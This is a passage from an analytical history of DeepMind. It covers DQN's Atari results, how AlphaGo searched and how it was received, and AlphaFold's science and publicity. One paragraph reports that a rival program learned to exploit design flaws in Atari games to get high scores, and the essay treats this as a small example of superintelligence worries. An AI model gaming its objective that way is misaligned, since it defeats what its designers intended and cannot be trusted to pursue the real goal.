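The Pong scores help explain Hassabis's story about DQN's early failures. Random play loses by about 20 points, so when DQN was losing every game 21–0, it was doing no better than chance. It jerked the bat around, and Hassabis wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early. When DQN finally won a point, he thought it might be luck. The game's built-in opponent had an unfair advantage because it knew exactly where the ball was. Two earlier learning programs also did badly at Pong, losing by 17 and 19 points even with hand-designed visual features. In Hassabis's account, the team had "a couple of different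 ways of trying to attack this" and one of them eventually worked. He doesn't mention using ideas from neuroscience at that point.

### Forty-nine games

The *Nature* paper extended the tests to 49 games. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that DQN had beaten earlier machine learning methods at 43 of them. In more than half of the 49 games, it reached over 75% of the level of a professional human tester.

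On this scale, random play scores 0% and the professional scores 100%. The same formula gives DQN about 560% at Breakout and 6% at Seaquest when applied to the 2013 scores, which used a less practised human for comparison. The phrase "human-level control" in the paper's title is therefore fair only as a loose description of the whole set, because DQN played some games far better than a person and others far worse.

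DQN was also less general than it looked, because only its learning method carried over from game to game. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game, which was new and impressive, but it trained a new network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, says that a network trained on one game "could not play another game well". Legg's 2011 milestone for human-level AI also required a machine to transfer what it learned between games, which DQN did not do.

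### Did replay come from the hippocampus?

Kumaran and Hassabis put experience replay first among DQN's features and called it "neurobiologically inspired". They explained that the hippocampus rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest and sleep. DQN's performance fell severely when the researchers switched replay off, so if the idea came from the brain, neuroscience deserves much of the credit for DeepMind's first big result.

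The *Neuron* review makes the same claim more strongly, saying that theories of memory "directly inspired" replay. It cites the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to the slower-learning neocortex.

The 2013 paper doesn't mention the brain. It credits replay to Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist who worked on learning robots. Lin had tested replay as one of three ways to speed up reinforcement learning in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992). The main statement of complementary learning systems theory dates from 1995, so Lin did not get the idea from it.

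Neither Hassabis nor Dharshan Kumaran, who had worked with him on the amnesia study, is an author of the 2013 paper. Both helped write the *Nature* version, which does discuss the brain, and writing is the only contribution it lists for Kumaran. This suggests, but does not establish, that the two neuroscientists added the neuroscience once the program worked. Hassabis could easily have suggested replay in conversation, and a short technical paper credits whoever published a technique first, regardless of what made its own authors think of it.

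DeepMind also has a better defence, which is that DQN used replay for a different purpose than Lin did. Machado, in *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, a university lecture course, points out that Lin wanted replay to get more use out of each experience, which a program would otherwise use once and throw away. Lin was not trying to break up the similarity between consecutive experiences, and even thought that replaying a sequence backwards could work better. DQN used replay largely to mix experiences up. This is much closer to the memory theory, which is partly about how a network that learns similar things in a row overwrites what it already knows. DeepMind may therefore have taken the mechanism from Lin but revived it because of ideas about the hippocampus.

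However, "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) gives a simpler reason for using experience replay. Most deep learning methods assume that their training examples are independent of one another, but frames from a game are not. An engineer could have seen that problem without knowing about the hippocampus. Hassabis and colleagues themselves say the memory theory also began as a solution to a problem with artificial neural networks, so some of what DeepMind took from neuroscience had originally come from AI.

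*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), a later refinement of DQN, replayed important experiences more often than others and beat the ordinary version at 41 of 49 games. The *Neuron* review describes this as replaying highly rewarding events, "just as" the hippocampus seems to do. But the program chose experiences by the size of the prediction error, as Machado explains, so an unpleasant surprise counted as much as a pleasant one. Mnih and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2013, modelled on "prioritized sweeping", a computing technique from 1993. In this case the parallel with the brain seems to have come later, and it isn't very close.

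Neuroscience probably made DeepMind more confident in reinforcement learning, and perhaps more willing to try experience replay. There is little evidence that DQN's algorithm came from neuroscience.

### Attention and language models

The brain has even less to do with the technology Google DeepMind now depends on. Gemini, like other large language models, is based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each word in a passage, a transformer calculates how much weight to give the other words. This is called "attention", which sounds like a term from psychology.

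The *Neuron* review, which came out at almost the same time, has a section on attention that shows how one might argue that the brain influenced the transformer. It describes how people and other primates look at a scene by moving their attention from one part to the next, and how AI researchers copied this in programs that take "glimpses" of an image. Other programs used attention to select items from their own memory, which helped with machine translation. Hassabis and colleagues also trace that kind of memory to neuroscience, and one could argue that this influence extends to the transformer.

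The link between neuroscience and language models is weak. The review describes the brain as saving effort by not processing everything at once, whereas the transformer became so useful largely because it can process a whole passage in parallel during training. The review also lists learning from a handful of examples as a human strength that AI should copy, but language models became powerful mainly by learning from enormous quantities of text.

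DeepMind's general reply is that people look for the wrong kind of influence from neuroscience. The *Neuron* review concedes that the field has rarely supplied a finished solution, and says it has more often raised good questions and given researchers a first lead. The review also calls biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and says that for an engineer what works is all that matters in the end. In *AI and Neuroscience*, a post on the company's website, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) accepted that new statistical methods and faster computers had contributed to recent progress, and called ideas from neuroscience an "often overlooked" contribution.

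This position is reasonable and seems accurate for episodic control and elastic weight consolidation, but it claims so little that the success of transformers could hardly count against it. Hassabis was bolder when he discussed complementary learning systems around 2016. In Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*, he said the theory would probably continue to provide a framework for research in "the quest to develop Artificial General Intelligence". In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he has no doubt that foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as Gemini, will form the backbone of any future AGI. His two examples of the kind of breakthrough that might still be needed are transformers and deep reinforcement learning, and only the second has much connection with the brain.

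Hassabis still defines AGI by comparison with the brain, requiring a machine to match everything the human mind can do. Neuroscience seems to have shaped his goal more than DeepMind's methods.

### What people saw

Games also made the research easy to show to people who didn't understand neural networks. With the *Nature* paper, DeepMind released a video of DQN learning Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall. After 600 rounds, DQN had learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back.

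The demonstrations soon became more elaborate. In June 2016, DeepMind reported human-level results on many tasks in Labyrinth, its own set of 3D mazes, and described simulated creatures that played "ant soccer" and simulated humanoids that ran a slalom (DeepMind, 2016). AlphaGo had already drawn a much larger audience by then.

In a blog post, Kumaran and Hassabis moved directly from Atari to the benefits of general AI. They imagined asking Google to plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and hoped that algorithms like DQN would lead to discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. They ended with Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The post included both steps of DeepMind's mission. Moving from games to science is a big step, however, because climate scientists get no running score and cannot rerun a century of climate.

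It is hard to see where a warning would have fitted in. In Breakout, the worst a program can do is lose. The game's designers have already decided what counts as a good result, so observers don't have to ask whether the program has the right goal, and someone can reset the game whatever the program does.

Mnih and colleagues mention that a rival method, which evolved its strategies by trial and error, had learned to exploit design flaws in several Atari games. This could have served as a warning, since a machine that gets a high score in a way its designers never intended is a small example of what people who worry about superintelligence fear. The researchers cite it only as a reason to distrust the rival's scores, which is fair enough in a technical comparison.

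Legg had an even better reason to see the Atari work as more than a game, because learning many games was part of his own milestone for human-level AI. Most other people who watched the video saw a computer getting very good at Breakout, but Legg also took the progress as a sign of how much time was left to make AGI safe.

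## AlphaGo and what its audiences concluded about AGI

AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 had a far larger audience than DQN, and that audience included government officials and rival founders.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible games, compared with about 10<sup>123</sup> in chess. Chess programs also have an easy way to judge a position, because a queen is worth more than a pawn. In Go every stone is worth the same, and even the best players rely on patterns and intuition to judge a position.

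Hassabis had discussed the problem of Go with David Silver, who led the project, since they were undergraduates together at Cambridge. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis calls reaching champion level "an aside". He was more interested in the method, because he thought anything good enough for Go might work on other problems.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described two ways of making the search manageable. One neural network proposes moves, so the program can ignore most of the 250. Another judges positions, so the program need not follow each line to the end of the game. They built the system in four stages:

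1. They trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, to predict the move that the human player had chosen. It was right 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its connections to win more often. It beat the original in over 80% of games. Without looking ahead at all, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.
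3. They trained a "value network" to predict the winner from a position. At first it memorised whole games, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a result. They fixed this by taking 30 million positions from 30 million different games that the program had played against itself.
4. They combined the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position.

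At each step of a continuation, the search picks the move with the highest total of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average score that the move has earned so far, and *u* is a bonus:

*u* = *c* × *P* × √*N*<sub>total</sub> / (1 + *N*)

*P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, *N*<sub>total</sub> is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The bonus favours moves a good human player would consider, but it shrinks each time the search tries a move and grows when the search tries others instead. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, crude playout to the end of the game. It then uses this score to update every move that led there. Finally, AlphaGo plays the move the search has tried most often.

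Suppose *c* is 1, and the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B 0.01. The search tries A repeatedly and gets an average score of 0.1, while B, untried, has a score of 0. After 100 tries, A's total is about 0.15 and B's is 0.10, so the search stays with A. After 187 tries, B is just ahead, at 0.137 against 0.136, and the search tries it. If B then scores 0.4, the search will keep returning to it, and AlphaGo may play a move that few people would have chosen.

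The researchers used the policy network trained on human games in the search, although the self-trained one was stronger. They presumed that people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas the self-trained network concentrated on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore still relied on human habits to decide which moves to examine.

AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. It ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for that match, yet it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

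Silver and colleagues stressed that AlphaGo had learned by general-purpose methods, whereas Deep Blue evaluated positions using rules that people had written by hand. This is a fair description of AlphaGo's networks. When the researchers gave the policy network only the board and the history of moves, without their extra descriptions of the position, its accuracy fell by just 1.3 percentage points. The search is harder to transfer to other problems, because it requires an exact prediction of the position that will follow each move. The rules of Go make that possible, but no such rules exist for predicting a patient's response to a new drug.

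### Move 37 and move 78

Fan held the second professional rank, or dan, while Lee held the ninth and had won 18 world titles. Lee predicted he would win by a landslide, and Hassabis said DeepMind had put its chances at 50–50. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charities and Go organisations, as Hassabis (2016) had promised in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* before the first game.

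The most famous move was the 37th of the second game, which professional commentators thought must be a mistake. Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played it, so AlphaGo's preference for it must have come from its own practice and search.

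This is good evidence that AlphaGo could find ideas that the human players it learned from had missed. But the same post gives Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he found under great pressure, the same odds as move 37. Commentators called Lee's move brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake and lost. Hassabis now calls move 37 only a glimpse of creativity, and says that true invention would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

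### AlphaZero

AlphaGo's dependence on human games was an obvious limit to its generality. On the morning after the first game of the match, Hassabis told Byford that he planned to remove it, in an interview for The Verge titled *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, and AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and beat the best specialised programs. Hassabis says it could master any two-player game in which both players can see everything. That class is much wider than Go alone, but it excludes poker, where players hide their cards, and almost everything outside games. AlphaZero was a real step towards a general learning method, but it was still far from a system with all the abilities of a human mind.

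### When DeepMind said "AGI"

The day before the first game, DeepMind held a press conference for hundreds of journalists. Garlock (2016) reported in *Humanity the winner at Deep Mind Challenge Match, Google Chief Says* that Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman, said humanity would be the winner whatever the result. Hassabis was more cautious: "We’re many decades away from a real human AI; we’re still playing games."

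That is hard to reconcile with what he has since said about DeepMind's expectations. In 2016, AGI was about 14 years away by the estimate he recalls from 2010, and about 12 by Legg's forecast. Hassabis may have meant something more demanding than AGI by "real human AI", or he may have been modest before a match he might lose. He may also remember the 2010 estimate as firmer than it was. Whatever the reason, a journalist in the ballroom would have heard a much later date than the one on Legg's blog.

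DeepMind used different terms in different posts about AlphaGo. Hassabis's *AlphaGo* (2016), a post announcing the victory over Fan, referred only to AI. The post after the Seoul match used the term AGI, but to say how far away it was. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017), which announced the program's retirement after it had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, returned to the terms AI and "general algorithms".

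| Date | Occasion | Description of the goal | Uses mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Post on the victory over Fan | AI that uses general-purpose methods | Climate modelling, analysis of complex diseases |
| 8 March 2016 | Press conference in Seoul | "Real human AI", many decades away | – |
| 10 March 2016 | Interview with The Verge | General AI that learns from the ground up | Health care, phone assistants, scientific research |
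| March 2016 | Post after the match | AGI, still "a long way" off | Climate change, diagnosis of disease |
| May 2017 | Post on AlphaGo's retirement | Advanced general algorithms | New cures, lower energy use, new materials |
| March 2026 | Tenth-anniversary post | AGI, "on the horizon" | Science, medicine, productivity |

The uses are much the same throughout, which supports the view that the science framing was not just added later. The treatment of AGI changed much more. In 2016 DeepMind mentioned AGI to keep expectations down, but in 2026 Hassabis presented the match as an early step toward it.

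He also seems to have become more certain about what he was thinking in Seoul. In the anniversary post he writes that he knew the technology was ready for science the moment AlphaGo won, and at Stanford he said that work on AlphaFold started as soon as the team got home. But at the press conference after the last game, he said DeepMind had no clear idea what might come next and that the team had "just been focusing on the match", according to the AFP report *Google computer wins final game against S. Korean Go master* (2016). He may have been keeping an unannounced project quiet. A few days earlier he had told Byford that science was what excited him most, and that he would like an AI to help find a new particle in the data at CERN. So he already wanted to use AI for science in 2016, but hindsight may make the move from Go to proteins seem more direct than it was.

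His larger claim, that AlphaGo began the modern era of AI, is partly right. AlphaProof, which helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used AlphaZero's search and learning methods, and Hassabis says the latest Gemini models also use some of AlphaGo's techniques. But Google DeepMind also says the transformer, a Google Brain design, "revolutionized the field". Whichever contributed more to today's systems, AlphaGo probably drew more public attention to AI at the time.

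### How many people watched?

Hassabis now writes, without giving a source, that over 200 million people watched the match. The number may have come from a 2016 post in which Google reported 200 million page views for a hashtag about the match on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, and "tens of millions" of people watching live in China. Page views can include several visits by the same person and visits by people who read about the match but didn't watch it.

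SRS Networks' *AI Superpower*, a reposted newsletter item, has a still higher figure of about 280 million viewers in China alone, also without a source. Google estimated at the time that 60 million people in China watched the first game. If about that many watched each of the five games, the total would approach 300 million, but mostly by counting the same people several times. The English-language broadcast averaged only about 80,000 viewers. The live audience was probably in the tens of millions and overwhelmingly East Asian.

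The press coverage is hard to count too. A Google representative told Hassabis that over 3,300 articles about him had appeared in Korean overnight. The encyclopaedia article *Google DeepMind* reports a search of the news database LexisNexis that found 1,842 stories mentioning the company in the whole of 2016, and 1,363 in 2019. The Korean figure and the 2016 count can both be right only if the database missed most of the Korean press. The search is therefore a poor measure of coverage in the countries where the match mattered most.

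Google evidently thought the event was important. Schmidt attended the first game and Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, came for the third, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). The publicity continued long after the match. The documentary *AlphaGo* came out in 2017, won awards, and became free to watch on DeepMind's YouTube channel in March 2020. People who missed the games could then watch them as a story whose result and importance were already settled.

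### Go players

Professional players learned from AlphaGo by copying it. Xu Ying, a Chinese professional, recalled that teachers never let children play on the "3-3 point", close to the corner, early in a game. Ke Jie opened with that move in his first game against AlphaGo in May 2017, and said afterwards that he had deliberately imitated the program to see how it would respond to its own strategy. In The World of Chinese's *The alpha and omega of go* (2017), he concluded that in Go "no move can’t be played".

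Others reacted similarly. Kim Seongryong, who commentated in Korean, felt his own play had improved within the week of the Seoul match. Fan, who had lost all five of his games against AlphaGo, rose from 633rd in the world to around 300th by March 2016. When DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, the champion Shi Yue said they looked like games "from far in the future".

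DeepMind chose some of these quotations for its own posts, so they are bound to be favourable, and a few professionals cannot represent the tens of millions of people who play Go. But players' willingness to change their openings is better evidence than their praise, because a bad opening would lose them games. For these players, AlphaGo was, on a small scale, the tool for discovery that Hassabis hoped AI would become for scientists.

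The tool also had a downside that Hassabis tends to omit. Lee retired in November 2019, saying that AI was an entity that could not be defeated. The comparison with science is imperfect here, because a biologist who gets a protein's structure from a machine can use it in the next experiment, whereas a Go champion's work is largely to be better at Go than everybody else.

### China's plan

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council published a national plan for AI. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the government aimed to catch up with the United States by 2020 and to lead the world a decade later. The plan came 16 months after Lee's defeat and less than two months after Ke's. Chinese authorities had blocked live coverage of Ke's match, which suggests they took the loss seriously, at least as a matter of prestige.

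Many Western analysts call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The Belfer Center at Harvard and the Council on Foreign Relations both apply the phrase to the Seoul match. The Council adds that many of China's leading computer scientists attended, and argues that China learned from the match that AI would be critical to economic and military power and that the country was behind.

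There is less independent evidence for this than the number of reports suggests. Two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that the matches helped persuade politicians to invest. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) and Quartz both rely on these two people. The investor Kai-Fu Lee makes the Sputnik comparison in a book extract on the Asia Society site. He was well placed to see the reaction, because his venture capital fund has its offices in Beijing's main technology district, but as an investor in Chinese AI he also benefits if people believe that a national race has begun.

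The main objection is that the government was already working on its plan. Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* quotes a May 2017 New York Times article reporting that China had already spent billions on AI research and was preparing a new multibillion-dollar initiative. So Ke's defeat came too late to have started the plan, though it may have added urgency. Lee's defeat could have started it, because 16 months is long enough to write a national strategy. But a government that had spent billions by early 2017 had probably been interested in AI before March 2016.

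The comparison with Sputnik largely holds despite the objection. The United States was already building a satellite when Sputnik was launched, and the shock made an existing programme larger and more urgent. AlphaGo probably had a similar effect in China, and likely in South Korea too. The South Korean government announced a trillion won (about $863 million) for AI research two days after the Seoul match. Officials could not have devised the whole policy in two days, but the match gave them a good opportunity to announce it.

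The Chinese government seems to have come away from the match believing in AI more than in AGI. Its plan ranged from voice recognition to robots for exploring the deep sea and the Arctic, and included military uses. A state might want these things from many specialised systems, but it would have had less reason to draw up such a list if it expected one system to do practically every cognitive task.

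### Rival founders

OpenAI's founders launched the company in December 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Lee in Seoul and more than a month before DeepMind announced the victory over Fan, so the Lee match cannot explain their decision. Emails from 2015 and 2016 that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that the founders feared DeepMind's lead, and the earlier emails predate the match.

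At least one OpenAI founder also knew about AlphaGo's technology well before the public did. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to help start OpenAI, co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and its list of contributions includes him among those who designed and trained the networks. *Nature* received the paper on 11 November 2015, so he knew how good DeepMind was before the televised match.

Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and then failed to buy it, praised the company in public during these months but worried about its lead. RCR Wireless' *Google artificial intelligence beats master Go player* (2016) quotes him congratulating DeepMind on an earlier AlphaGo victory and adding that many experts had thought such a win was ten years away. This also gave him a reason for alarm, since it meant that DeepMind was moving much faster than expected. AlphaGo may well have strengthened the rival founders' fear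 in 2016, but they already believed in AGI and cared who would build it first.

This matters for the dispute about Hassabis and Legg because, even before the Seoul match, DeepMind's public story differed from the one that motivated its rivals. The people most alarmed by DeepMind had not learned about AGI from its public talk of climate models and cures. Musk had heard about superintelligence from Hassabis in private.

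### AI's power, AGI or fear

The general public is the hardest audience to assess, because most of the evidence is about attention. Sales of Go boards rose in Korea, and American searches for the rules of the game increased. People were clearly interested, but somebody who buys a Go board may have no view about AGI.

Individual reactions were often uneasy. One Chinese reporter in Seoul was excited by AlphaGo's first win but felt a kind of despair after the second. A Korean who helps run a startup incubator in the city described the same sadness. Ken Jennings, who lost to an IBM computer on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, wondered what would happen when tens of millions of people, not just a few champions, no longer felt needed. His fear was about work and self-respect, and it applied even to machines that had no harmful goals and could do only one job.

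Experts disagreed about what the result meant for the long term. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher already concerned about keeping powerful systems under human control, said that faster progress made the question more urgent. The French AI expert Jean-Gabriel Ganascia saw no reason for fear and thought machines might never reproduce common sense. He hoped for benefits in medicine and space exploration. Both men seem to have interpreted the match according to views they already held.

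The most widespread belief was probably that AI had become powerful. Anyone could understand a champion losing without knowing what a neural network was, and the defeat came about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. Believing in AGI required generalizing from one board game to practically everything people can do, which DeepMind itself discouraged in 2016. Fear spread too, but people mostly feared losing a job, a title or a national lead. Those who feared a superintelligent machine escaping control were largely people who had already feared it before the match.

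## AlphaFold as evidence that AI serves science

AlphaFold was the next DeepMind program to become famous after AlphaGo, which had beaten a Go champion admired by millions. AlphaFold outperformed other computer programs at a problem most people had never heard of, and biologists could use its answers. Hassabis and his colleagues have since treated it as the main evidence for the second step of DeepMind's mission, using intelligence to solve everything else.

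### The protein problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Antibodies, for instance, are Y-shaped, which helps them latch on to viruses and bacteria. In his acceptance speech for the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids should fully determine the shape. If so, a computer could in theory work out the shape from the sequence, which is much easier to measure.

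Predicting a protein's shape is difficult because there are so many possibilities. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, so checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet real proteins can fold within milliseconds. Biologists could find a shape by experiment, but this could take years and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per protein, according to DeepMind's January 2020 post *AlphaFold*.

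Hassabis came across the protein-folding problem as a student. In McDowell's transcript, he recalls a friend at Cambridge who talked about it obsessively in the pub over table football. He told Manyika it was a "root node" problem, meaning a solution would open up new branches of research, in this case on diseases and drugs.

Protein folding also suited DeepMind's methods. In 2018 Evans, Jumper and colleagues told other researchers that it had "clear goals and rich data", in their slides *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*. The data were public, and by 2020 the Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures, covering around 100,000 different proteins.

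The researchers trained AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, to put atoms where experimenters had found them, although Hassabis usually describes the goal as minimising the protein's free energy, as nature presumably does. In practice, the clear goal came from the rich experimental data. Few fields have 100,000 solved examples to learn from, so protein folding is a less typical scientific problem than it sounds.

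In an announcement first posted in December 2018, Senior, Jumper and Hassabis wrote that they had been working on AlphaFold for two years. This supports Hassabis's recollection that the work began soon after the match in Seoul.

### From a sequence to a shape

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explained how AlphaFold 2 works:

1. The program takes a protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences. It lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. If a similar protein has a known structure, the program can use that too.
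2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, to hold what it works out about how those two amino acids relate to each other.
3. A neural network called the Evoformer passes both tables through 48 blocks, and in each block the tables update each other. The related sequences contain clues because amino acids that touch tend to change together over the course of evolution. If two columns vary together, those positions are probably close to each other in the folded protein.
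4. Within the second table, the network also compares pairs in triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) These comparisons push the table towards distances that could all be true of one shape.
5. A "structure module" then treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them into place. It can break the chain for a while, which lets it adjust every part at once.
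6. The program feeds its results back in and repeats the process, making four passes in all.
7. It puts out coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

Some protein structures are much harder for AlphaFold to predict than others. It found the final shape of one bacterial protein within the network's first few blocks, but for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly all of them.

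The confidence scores make the predictions much more useful, because a wrong structure can look as convincing as a right one. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores against 10,795 structures that were newer than anything in the training data. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.76, which is good enough for a biologist to know roughly which parts to trust.

The researchers also expanded the training data by using an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and keeping the predictions with the highest confidence. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from real structures. Training took about a week and a half on 128 processor cores, a modest amount of computing even then.

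### CASP13 and CASP14

Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask research groups to predict protein structures that experimenters have recently found but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program puts close to the right place. A score of about 90 is informally considered as good as an experimental result.

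DeepMind first entered the CASP protein structure prediction assessment in 2018, at CASP13, with an earlier version of AlphaFold. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans et al., 2020) reports the results for the hardest category, proteins with no similar known structure to copy. AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of 43 domains (parts of a protein that fold separately), and the next best method did so for 14.

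AlQuraishi (2018), who also competed in the contest, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that DeepMind had made nearly two contests' worth of progress in one. But he pointed out that AlphaFold built on about seven years of academic work on using evolutionary data to infer which amino acids are in contact. AlphaFold predicted how probable different distances were between pairs of amino acids, used these probabilities to score possible shapes, and adjusted the shape step by step to improve its score. AlQuraishi attributed roughly half of the improvement to a few simple ideas like this one and half to excellent engineering.

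He also thought an academic group would not have got the same headlines. The advance between the previous two contests had been about as large, but hardly anyone outside the field had noticed. He attributed the difference to DeepMind's "publicity machine". Still, he thought the attention was good for the field and that the team was "in it for the science".

AlQuraishi guessed that programs might get the overall shape of most proteins right in four years if the trend continued, but it took only two. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and 87.0 in the hardest category. Its typical error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

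DeepMind called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge". The organisers of the CASP contest also used the word "solution", in *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). A later review, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, was slightly less enthusiastic. AlphaFold 2 matched experimental accuracy for about 80% of targets with a known relative, but only 35% of those without one.

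### What AlphaFold leaves out

Jumper and colleagues specified that they had addressed the structure prediction "component" of the protein folding problem. AlphaFold 2 gives a protein's probable final shape, but not how the chain folds into it. Its intermediate predictions are steps in a calculation and need not resemble anything a real protein does.

The program also depends heavily on comparing evolutionarily related sequences, and its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 of them. It is much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins, as some parts of large molecular machines do.

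In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a "static snapshot", but real proteins move and change shape as they work. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs, but a living cell has long cascades of such interactions.

AlQuraishi had also pointed out in 2018 that a high overall score can hide errors in one small region, which may be the part a biologist cares about, such as the site where a drug would bind.

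### The free database

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put AlphaFold's predicted protein structures in a free public database. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) noted that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold predicted structures for almost all human proteins. In July 2022 DeepMind extended the database to nearly every catalogued protein, about 200 million.

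Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the structures would have been very valuable, perhaps worth billions of dollars, if Google had kept them private. He gave two good reasons for releasing them: no single organisation could have explored more than a fraction of their uses, and AlphaFold had learned from public data, so it was right to give something back. Releasing them is probably the strongest evidence in AlphaFold's history that Hassabis cared about science for its own sake.

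He says that three million researchers in 190 countries now use AlphaFold "pretty much every day". The total is plausible for a free database that is easy to search, but the daily use is harder to believe, because few biologists need a new protein structure every day.

Individual cases are more convincing. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped judge CASP14, said that AlphaFold had let his group solve a structure it had been stuck on for nearly a decade. DeepMind also worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. Few people had been doing the slow experimental work on these diseases, but the initiative's researchers could start with a predicted structure and go straight to looking for drugs.

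### A milestone becomes a proof

DeepMind connected AlphaFold to its larger purpose from the start, and more confidently as the results improved. In December 2018, Senior, Jumper and Hassabis called it DeepMind's "first significant milestone" in showing that AI research could speed up discovery. In January 2020, the company wrote that it hoped AI breakthroughs would "one day" serve as a platform for understanding fundamental scientific problems.

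Ten months later, after CASP14, DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), a new post with the same main title, repeated that sentence almost word for word. This time the company presented it as its hope when it started a decade earlier, and added, "we’re starting to see that vision realised". DeepMind may well have had this hope in 2010, but the post would lead a reader to think that AlphaFold had fulfilled a founding plan whose wording came from the same year as the result.

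Journalists repeated the account. On the day of the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reported that Hassabis had always regarded the games as "stepping stones" to AI that helps people understand the world. The November post did not mention AGI. People could admire AlphaFold and the company that made it without having any opinion about AGI.

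The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry gave the story much more authority. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of it for predicting protein structures, and David Baker, whose group had come second at CASP14, received the other half for designing new proteins. The committee honoured a result in chemistry, not a theory about AGI, which is easy to forget when people introduce Hassabis as a Nobel laureate before asking him about AGI.

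The documentary *The Thinking Game* also invites viewers to see AlphaFold, a protein program, as progress towards AGI. It follows Hassabis and DeepMind's pursuit of AGI and presents AlphaFold as the great success of the later part. The events are real, but AlphaFold has this role partly because a film about a quest needs a triumph.

By 2026, Manyika and Hassabis were explicitly citing AlphaFold as evidence that AI serves science. Introducing the conversation in *Daedalus*, Manyika wrote that Hassabis's ultimate goal was to use AI to solve problems in science and called AlphaFold the "first proof point for this vision". In Fortune, Hassabis called AlphaFold "the proof point" that AI could transform human health, and at Stanford he spoke of "solving all disease".

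### What the proof proves

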